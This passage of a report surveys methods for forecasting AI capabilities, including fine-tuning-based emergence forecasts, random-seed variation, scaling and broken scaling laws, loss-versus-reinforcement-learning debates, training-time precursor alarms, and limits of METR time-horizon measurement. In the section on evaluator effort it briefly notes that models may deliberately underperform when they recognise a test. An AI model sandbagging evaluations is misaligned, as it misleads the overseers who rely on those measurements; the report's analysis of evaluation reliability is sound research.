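Snell and colleagues worked on the harder problem of locating a threshold before any model has crossed it. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of a particular task. A fine-tuned model shows an ability at a higher loss, and therefore earlier in a series of improving models, than a model that only gets a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data brings the jump further forward. They described the shift with the formula

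E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are fitted constants. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, measured E each time, and fitted the curve to the results. Then they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

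They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, all of which were at or close to chance on the four test tasks. They then used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find where the abilities actually appeared. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers also left out the best of the small checkpoints to measure how early the method could have worked. The last column of the table converts these leads into months, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

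| Task | Greatest lead, as a factor of compute | Lead in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 11 months |
| School math problems | 3.9 | 10 months |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 | 6 months |
| Everyday knowledge | 1.9 | 5 months |

These are real forecasts of jumps, made from models that barely showed the ability, so for these tasks the apparent limit was practical. However, the margin of 0.1 is fairly generous. The same study forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve a set of difficult programming problems at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model in the series, which has 70 billion parameters. By the series' scaling law, reaching that loss would have taken about 325 billion parameters, with a forecast range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 at that scale could therefore mean a large difference in cost. Meta never trained the model that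 would have tested this forecast.

The method needs training examples, often at least a few hundred, and for a dangerous ability these would be successful attacks or weapons work. It may also work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. If fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability in today's model, anyone who can fine-tune that model can use the ability now. If the model's weights are public or stolen, a forecast of when the ability will appear with ordinary prompting would therefore overstate the warning time.

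### Identical set-ups, different abilities

All of these methods assume that a model's size, data and compute determine what it can do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training the same model many times. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the model's random starting values and the order of its training data.

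In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

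This explains how both sides of the dispute could be partly right. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, and models still fell into these two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. The probability that a run succeeds changes smoothly with model size, except for an abrupt change at a minimum size, below which no model succeeded and at which some did. Most runs failed until models were larger, so a developer who trained several small models could get an early warning from any that happened to succeed.

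Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers retrained only part of an existing one. They took the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random numbers, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run with only 10%. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned to give an answer in multiple-choice form, so this is weaker evidence than full retraining would provide. But in small models trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, most runs of the largest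 size learned the correct grammatical rule perfectly, and some learned a wrong rule and scored zero.

These experiments are the closest thing in AI to meteorologists' paired runs, because the results differ even when everything a forecaster would normally know is identical. If half the runs of a given set-up succeed, the best forecast before training is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and no skill against that set-up's own success rate. The loss on general text formed a single narrow group across the 80 Qwen runs, so, as with climate and weather, the average was predictable even though the particular outcome was not.

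Random variation between seeds may therefore set an intrinsic limit on forecasting, but the comparison with weather is incomplete. Two seeds give unrelated starting values. To find a limit like Lorenz's, researchers would have to start training from nearly identical values, keep shrinking the difference and see whether the results still diverge. A developer also knows the seed, and could produce the same model again on a computer that repeated every operation exactly. But as with Popper's discoveries, the only sure way to learn what a seed leads to may be to train the model.

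*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in fully trained language models. The study used Pythia, a public series with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The main test was whether a model could continue a sequence that had already appeared in its prompt. This ability appeared suddenly, at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

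The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier model could do most of the task. Each test used a single prompt, and the abilities were very simple, but the result gives a reason for the jump that lies inside the model and doesn't depend on the score.

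Someone monitoring the right components of a model during training might see a jump coming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern, based on the earlier appearance of one component the ability needs. The forecasts put the runs in almost exactly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a typical lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. In a 60-day run, that would be nine days. In an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, the simple version of this warning gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, and a stricter version gave none. So some of the random variation between seeds becomes predictable once training is under way, at least for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand.

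This randomness reduces lead time more when it affects a wider range of model sizes. In these experiments, larger models nearly always succeeded on the tasks where some smaller models succeeded and others failed. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a dangerous ability at one level of compute and 90% do at three times that level. If compute grows fivefold a year, the random seed could shift the date the ability appears by up to about eight months, which is small in a five-year forecast but longer than some of the lead times Snell and colleagues achieved. The first model with the ability would also tend to appear early in that range, because if five developers each have a 20% chance of producing one, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will. Nobody has measured the range for a dangerous ability in a frontier model, because a developer would have to repeat its most expensive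 training run many times.

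## Forecasting from smaller models and from earlier in training

A developer can train many smaller, cheaper models before its largest training run and test the large model during the run. It can't afford to repeat that run to see how much the result varies.

### From small runs to a loss, and from a loss to a score

A developer forecasts a large model's loss by fitting the scaling law L = aC^(−b) + c to a series of small models built by the same recipe. To forecast a task score, it needs another curve that relates the small models' scores to their losses. A common form is

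score = u + v·e^(wL)

The developer estimates the constants u, v and w from the small models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes this as the best case, because plotting the score against e^(wL) then gives a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Any error in the loss forecast carries over into the score forecast, and often grows. Suppose success on a task rises along an S-curve from 10% to 90% as loss falls by 0.05. If the forecast loss corresponds to a 50% success rate but could be off by 0.01 either way, the success rate could be anywhere from 29% to 71%.

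The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the loss formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of the company's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results. From models with at most a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using

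−(average of log success rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI's formula has the same form as the one Hu and colleagues later used for tiny success rates, but it uses compute instead of model size. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also reported that a trend reversed on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

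These were real forecasts, but predicting across a 10,000-fold increase in compute gave no more advance warning than the length of the training run. They also covered programming problems that small models could already solve some of the time.

### Forecasting from other people's models

Few people outside the largest companies can afford to train such a series. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 models that others had already released, from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Compute alone is a poor predictor of capability across families, because some recipes produce much more capable models from the same amount of compute.

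The researchers collected each model's scores on eight standard tests and looked for common patterns in them. One general score explained nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three scores, roughly for general ability, reasoning and programming, explained about 97%. They then assumed two relationships, with S standing for these scores:

S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = βS + α

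The constants θ and ν vary by model family, while β and α are the same for every model. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a forecaster can use data from all of them to estimate the second relationship.

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues estimated β and α from the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They then predicted how the 30 stronger models would score on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions based on training compute. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the formulas still worked for 20 newer models released by that September.

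The same method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, on tasks that take many actions in a row, from models that scored more than 10% lower. Programming skill mattered most in these predictions. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers tested the predictions on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one set of agent tasks and only GPT-4 for the other.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs test results from the model being forecast. To predict GPT-4's score as an agent, the researchers calculated S from GPT-4's own results on ordinary tests. This is useful when the harder test is expensive or dangerous to run, but it gives no warning before the model exists. Forecasting an unbuilt model would also require predicting its S from compute. That relationship is usually estimated from three to five models per family, and it holds only if the next model follows the same recipe.

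### How often task scores follow a curve

To find out how often such forecasts work, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores on 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and fitted the expected curve closely. On the other 28, scores rose and fell, got worse as models improved, stayed flat and then jumped, showed no trend, or varied too much to show a clear curve.

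The 39% is the share of tasks with a well-behaved curve, not the share of forecasts that came true. On a noisy task, a forecaster could still do better than by predicting no change. Some of the irregular results may also come from how the experiments were set up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. One of them, a reading test called BoolQ, showed no trend in one study, apparently because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was easier to see in the other study, which covered a wider range. A developer that trains models across a wide range of losses might therefore find more than 39% of tasks predictable.

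But the comparison also showed that scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one study and rose and fell in the other. The two studies had used different numbers of answer options, among other details. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better or worse than models trained on another, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code.

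Holding the training data fixed removes much of this problem. Du and colleagues found a link between loss and ability across model sizes, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that with fixed data the link also holds across model designs and tokenizers. This helps a developer plan the large version of a model it has already tried at small scale, but it helps much less with forecasts several generations ahead, because developers keep changing their data.

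### Why a break is invisible from far away

Even a smooth curve through the small models can bend beyond them. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope one or more times. With a single break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error on a task, x is the amount of compute or data, and a is the error that would remain however large x became. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. The constant c₁ is how much steeper the curve becomes after the break.

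When x is far below d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is almost zero and the bracket is almost 1, so the error follows the ordinary scaling law a + b·x^(−c₀). When x is far above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−c₁) and the curve falls much faster. Since d, f and c₁ appear only inside the bracket, data from far below the break contain almost no information about them. The table shows how far the removable error has dropped below the old curve for two invented breaks, both with c₁ = 3.

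| Scale, as a share of the break's | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00003% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 52% |
| 1 | 19% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 91% |

At twice the scale of the break, the gradual and sharp breaks look nearly the same. At half the scale of the break, a forecaster would probably notice the gradual one but would have no realistic chance of noticing the sharp one. If identical runs varied by 5%, it would take almost 30,000 runs at that scale just to average the noise down to the size of the signal. More runs would help in principle, but no developer could pay for that many. If the break comes from something absent from the small runs, such as a new training method, more of those runs wouldn't help.

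Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem with four-digit addition. They trained small models on different numbers of examples and averaged the results for each number over more than 1,000 random seeds. The break in the curve came at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the break, by which point the improvement had already begun.

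The formula works well once the data include a break. It gave the best extrapolations on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image tasks, while the best of four rival formulas did so on only 10% and 14%. But most of these fits included data from around a break, so they are evidence about how well the formula forecasts the rest of a rise, not its start. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues addresses this problem by shifting the break down into the range that weaker models cover.

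### What pretraining loss leaves out

All these methods were easier to use when most of a model's ability came from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models also use more compute when answering. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this as a shift away from scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of earlier models, and OpenAI soon retired it. The large improvements in o1, o3 and GPT-5 came through reinforcement learning.

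A developer measures pretraining loss before any of this happens, so two models can have the same loss and very different abilities. Anthropic published figures for several OpenAI models in December 2026, using its own version of the Epoch index. The table shows those figures as summarized by the Chinese technology blog 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
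|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 came third of the four models, though anyone forecasting from loss alone would have expected it to be the strongest. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with practically no change in pretraining loss, so a forecaster watching that loss would have had no warning of the gain. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds on its own index, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress.

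These figures came out in an argument about whether to use loss to slow AI development. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could compare and use in shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so it contains the same information as loss. Companies would agree on perplexity limits and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

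overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses that OpenAI disclosed. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. In terms of the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token, these are 37%, 40% and 47%. A huge change in ability thus corresponds to a small change in loss, so even a good forecast of loss leaves a lot of uncertainty about what a model can do.

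Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This is a rough estimate of how much better the models must get, not of what they will then be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The timing is hard to forecast as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one break to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Someone who had extended the old line would have expected a fall of 0.15, the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, to take almost seven years, but at the new rate it takes less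 than one. OpenAI may well have predicted this from its own small runs, but outsiders had no access to them. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the sudden bend is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objected to using loss as a limit because it doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that loss is also difficult to compare between companies because it depends on each company's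 data and how it splits text into tokens.

The two companies disagree less about forecasting than the argument suggests. If the later stages of training stay the same, a lower loss should mean a more capable model, and a developer can forecast that loss from small runs. But the developer can't use loss to forecast the effect of changing the later stages, and Mowshowitz credits such changes with almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

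Reinforcement learning may have usable scaling laws of its own. Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to systems learning to play Connect Four and video games, and accurately extrapolated how the systems would improve. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to predict how much prompting stronger models to reason step by step would improve their results on school math problems. But their forecast covered only prompting, and a few months later OpenAI released models it had trained to reason this way. A full forecast today would need separate curves for pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute at answer time, and would have to account for how the three interact.

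### Detecting a jump and forecasting it

Once the large run has started, a developer can look for precursors inside the model. Howe's small models, which learned to continue a repeated pattern, suggest how much warning is possible.

Models continue a repeated sequence in two stages. A component in an early layer, called a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before. A component in a later layer, called an induction head, then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The induction head needs the previous-token head's information to work, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

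The 30 models had two layers each and learned an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability counted as present once repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 in two tests in a row. A drop of 2 makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The models met this criterion between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10, which happened 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975. The rank correlation between when the alarm went off and when the ability appeared was 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995).

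For comparison, Howe tried an alarm that went off when the training loss fell to a certain level, and chose that level in hindsight to make the alarm work as well as possible. It had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. In the worst case, it went off 25 steps after the ability had appeared.

A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that an alarm gives useful warning, because rank correlation only measures whether the alarms come in the right order. A rule that went off at the exact moment each model gained the ability would score a perfect 1 and give no warning. Howe calls the loss rule a "nowcast" because it detects the jump while it is happening. Howe originally planned to judge the alarms by correlation alone, reported this as a mistake, and now recommends always giving the correlation and the lead together.

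The models' behavior was even less useful for predicting the jump. They became slightly better at copying beforehand, but the timing of this early improvement had almost no relation to when the ability appeared (a rank correlation of −0.03).

### Intervals and blind tests

Howe also used 15 of the models to turn the alarm into a forecast, giving a 300-step interval that should contain the jump 90% of the time. It contained the jump in all 15 of the other models. A simple baseline is to predict that every model with these settings will gain the ability somewhere in the range seen before, which was 1,750 steps wide. The forecast was about six times as precise, but it was available only about 975 steps before the jump, while the baseline is available before training starts.

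Howe then fixed the whole rule in advance and tested it on new models. The interval contained the jump in all 10 runs with wider models and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in the six runs that Howe had set up so that the ability could not develop.

Some of this success was luck in the choice of tests, because neither of the changes tested had much effect on how long the models took to gain the ability. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between alarm and jump became 2.3 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step had about the same effect. A forecast of "975 steps from now" would have been wrong in both cases.

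The ratio between the two times was much more stable. Across 80 runs with different settings and languages, the alarm typically came at 0.843 of the time to the jump, with a range of 0.739 to 0.898. The forecast is then

time of jump ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. In all 5 runs with a learning rate that no earlier run had used, the jump fell within a fixed interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step. After an alarm at step 5,000, the jump would therefore be expected around step 5,950, and probably between 5,550 and 6,800.

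If the same ratio held in a 60-day run, forecasters would get the full nine days' notice only for an ability that arrived at the very end, and about three days' notice for one that arrived on day 20. Nobody knows why the ratio is near 0.84 or whether it would be similar for other abilities.

### A precursor without the ability

Howe tested for false alarms by training 15 models that could not gain the ability. Ten had no repetition in their training text, so they had nothing to learn it from, and five had only one layer, so they had no room for the second component. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

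This was less reassuring than it looked, because in the original language a previous-token head helped a model only when the text contained repetition, so the precursor and the ability always went together. The simple alarm failed in a "trap language", which Howe designed so that the previous token also helped to predict the next one in ordinary text. The precursor was therefore useful even to models that could never continue a repeated pattern, and the alarm went off in all 10 runs where that ability was impossible.

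The fix was to raise an alarm only when the previous-token head and some early improvement at copying appeared at the same test. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the early improvement also gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 models that later gained the ability. Together they gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 normal runs, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the jumps in ability, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Requiring both signs would normally delay an alarm, but models trained on the trap language also took longer to gain the ability.

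Across all the experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what it has to do in response to each one.

Howe found a related problem in 466 runs of grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The forecasting method that best avoided false alarms gave a median lead of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training process, the lead fell to zero, because the method's rule for withholding alarms relied on features of the old process. A developer that tunes an alarm on its previous models could lose its warning in the same way whenever it changes its training process.

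### From small models to large ones

The precursor also comes first in larger models. Howe examined checkpoints from seven public series of models in three families, with up to about a billion parameters. In one of them, OLMo 2, the previous-token head was already present after a billion tokens of training, when the model couldn't yet continue a repeated pattern. But these series had only one training run per configuration, and their checkpoints were far apart, so Howe could confirm the order of events but learn little about how precise a forecast could be.

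The rest of the evidence comes from one simple ability in two-layer models, which Howe trained on one consumer graphics card. A frontier developer has one run of its largest model and no blocked versions to compare it with. The developer could make blocked versions at smaller scale by leaving out the data an ability needs, as Howe suggests. But it would also have to know which component to watch, and for most dangerous abilities nobody has found such a component.

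## How well present capability is measured

Every method of forecasting AI capabilities starts from a measurement of existing models. When a forecaster extends a trend, an error in that measurement grows linearly, whereas small starting errors in weather forecasts grow exponentially. Even linear growth can make the forecast badly wrong.

Suppose the latest measurement of METR's task time horizon is wrong by e doublings. If the forecaster estimates the pace of progress as the average change over the past m months, the starting level is wrong by e and the monthly pace by e/m. For a forecast t months ahead, these add up to

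forecast error = e(1 + t/m)

Suppose the true horizon is 12 hours and doubles every four months, but a test puts it at 24 hours. A forecaster comparing this result with an accurate measurement from a year earlier would count four doublings instead of three, and would predict a horizon of 384 hours a year later instead of the correct 96. The twofold measurement error becomes a fourfold forecast error. Fitting a line through many models reduces this effect because the newest model has less influence on the estimated pace. If every measurement, past and present, is wrong by the same factor, the estimated pace is right and the forecast is wrong only by that factor.

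### Too few hard tasks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. That gap represents more than 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace, or about two years if it doubles every 207 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

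Most of the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is upward, with the interval running from 1.2 doublings below the central estimate to 2.5 doublings above it. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. It had 19 software engineering tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, METR could say fairly confidently that the horizon was more than a few hours, but not how much more.

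Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise, but only briefly. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. For Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, the top was 5.5 times the central estimate. METR says the error for earlier models was typically a factor of two in each direction. Even that range spans two doublings, or eight months of progress at the faster pace.

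Long tasks are also expensive to time. Having two people each do a 66-hour task would take 132 hours of labor. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Cotra doubts that human working time will remain a good measure of difficulty for projects that take weeks or months. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project often consists of smaller jobs that people can do in parallel. If long projects consisted only of such jobs, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and an 800-hour horizon would mean little. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a large project still need to understand how its parts fit together.

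### Work that is hard to score

By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments.

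The models had nevertheless improved. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently an evaluation can come close to METR's standard and still not be one that its staff would use. The two verbal grades are of little use to a forecaster because they show that the models improved but not how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

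Few benchmarks measure tasks whose answers are hard to check, which probably makes overall progress look faster than it is. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

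Measured capability also differs greatly between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. If horizons double every four months, that gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings is about two years of progress. Someone who used the software horizon to forecast an attack that required operating a computer this way would overestimate present capability by that much.

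### Uncertain human times

METR takes a task's length from the average time of the people who completed it, and its analysis treats that average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%.
- Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because such tasks are probably longer than the successful attempts suggest.
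- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress.

The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected if the errors affect short and long tasks about equally. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons are growing. METR acknowledges a similar risk because it estimated the length of most long tasks instead of timing them.

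The shape of the fitted curve also matters. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped that assumption, and the resulting time horizons did better on held-out results. Neither curve can be checked beyond the longest tasks, because there are no results there.

### How hard evaluators try

Even with perfect tasks, evaluators can underestimate a model by giving it a poor set-up. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a deliberately simple scaffold. It gave the model a command line, a way to run Python and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. The model solved about 33% of the problems, compared with 62.2% when it used the best public scaffold. Such scaffolds often use more computing power per problem and include instructions written for the test,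 such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and for writing test cases.

This difference carried over into their forecasts. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they predicted 55% and 66%. They think the gap was smaller on Cybench because people had put much less effort into getting good results on it. A small measured gap can therefore reflect a lack of effort, which is worrying for a dangerous capability because attackers may try harder than evaluators did.

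When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new set-ups. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, and the drop in task scores was statistically significant for both models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, but that could have been chance. In a smaller comparison on METR's enlarged set of tasks, the horizons barely changed. Switching between two competent general-purpose set-ups seems to matter much less than optimizing for a particular test.

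The kind of task can matter more. Cotra thought AI agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, even though METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Cotra's examples were agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer) and ported a large game, projects that would have taken people weeks or months.

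Models may also do worse on purpose when they recognize a test. METR's *Notes* describe research in which recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

### When the test changes

A forecaster who wants to predict capability from training compute needs both figures for the same models, but only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit had them. Costa attributes much of the gap to which developers disclose what:

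| Type of model | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight (anyone can download the model) | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a public compute estimate. Anyone fitting a curve from compute to time horizon therefore has to use a few older models and assume the relationship still holds for the newest ones. METR supplied 73% of the audit's main measurements, so a change to its test affects most of the evidence.

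METR's January revision shows how large that effect can be. The new test cut the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. This widened the gap between them from four doublings to almost six, though neither model had changed. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The revision also moves forecast dates. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old version and 131 on the new. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old version and 320 on the new. Starting from that model, a forecaster would expect AI to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after 2.3 years on the old version and 1.8 years on the new. The difference of about six months comes almost entirely from the change in measurement, since the two sets of models mostly overlap.

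In Costa's conversion between the versions, each old doubling equals about 1.2 new ones. The figure stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 when any single system was left out, so it doesn't depend on one odd result.

Conversions between tests can also depend on the mathematical scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gain of one unit on MMLU corresponded to a gain on MMLU-Pro of 0.98 units in log-odds, 1.3 in raw percentage points, and almost 2 in logarithms of the score. A forecaster could find the same progress on both tests or nearly twice as much on MMLU-Pro, depending on the scale.

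Costa suggests planning for the switch by choosing models that cover the full range of old scores and testing them on both versions. This gets harder if developers wait. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed major changes to run on the new software.

### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which includes data on how the company's researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Newsroom America adds that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original test.

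Naam argues from these data, and from figures that Google published in October, that influential charts of AI progress are badly misleading. For the same models, horizons converted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The best models from any developer on September 1 had a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

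One of Naam's three objections to this comparison is that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. At METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% time horizons, 26.7 hours at 80% reliability implies roughly 110 to 160 hours at 50%, far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable. A large part of the discrepancy could therefore come from the conversion.

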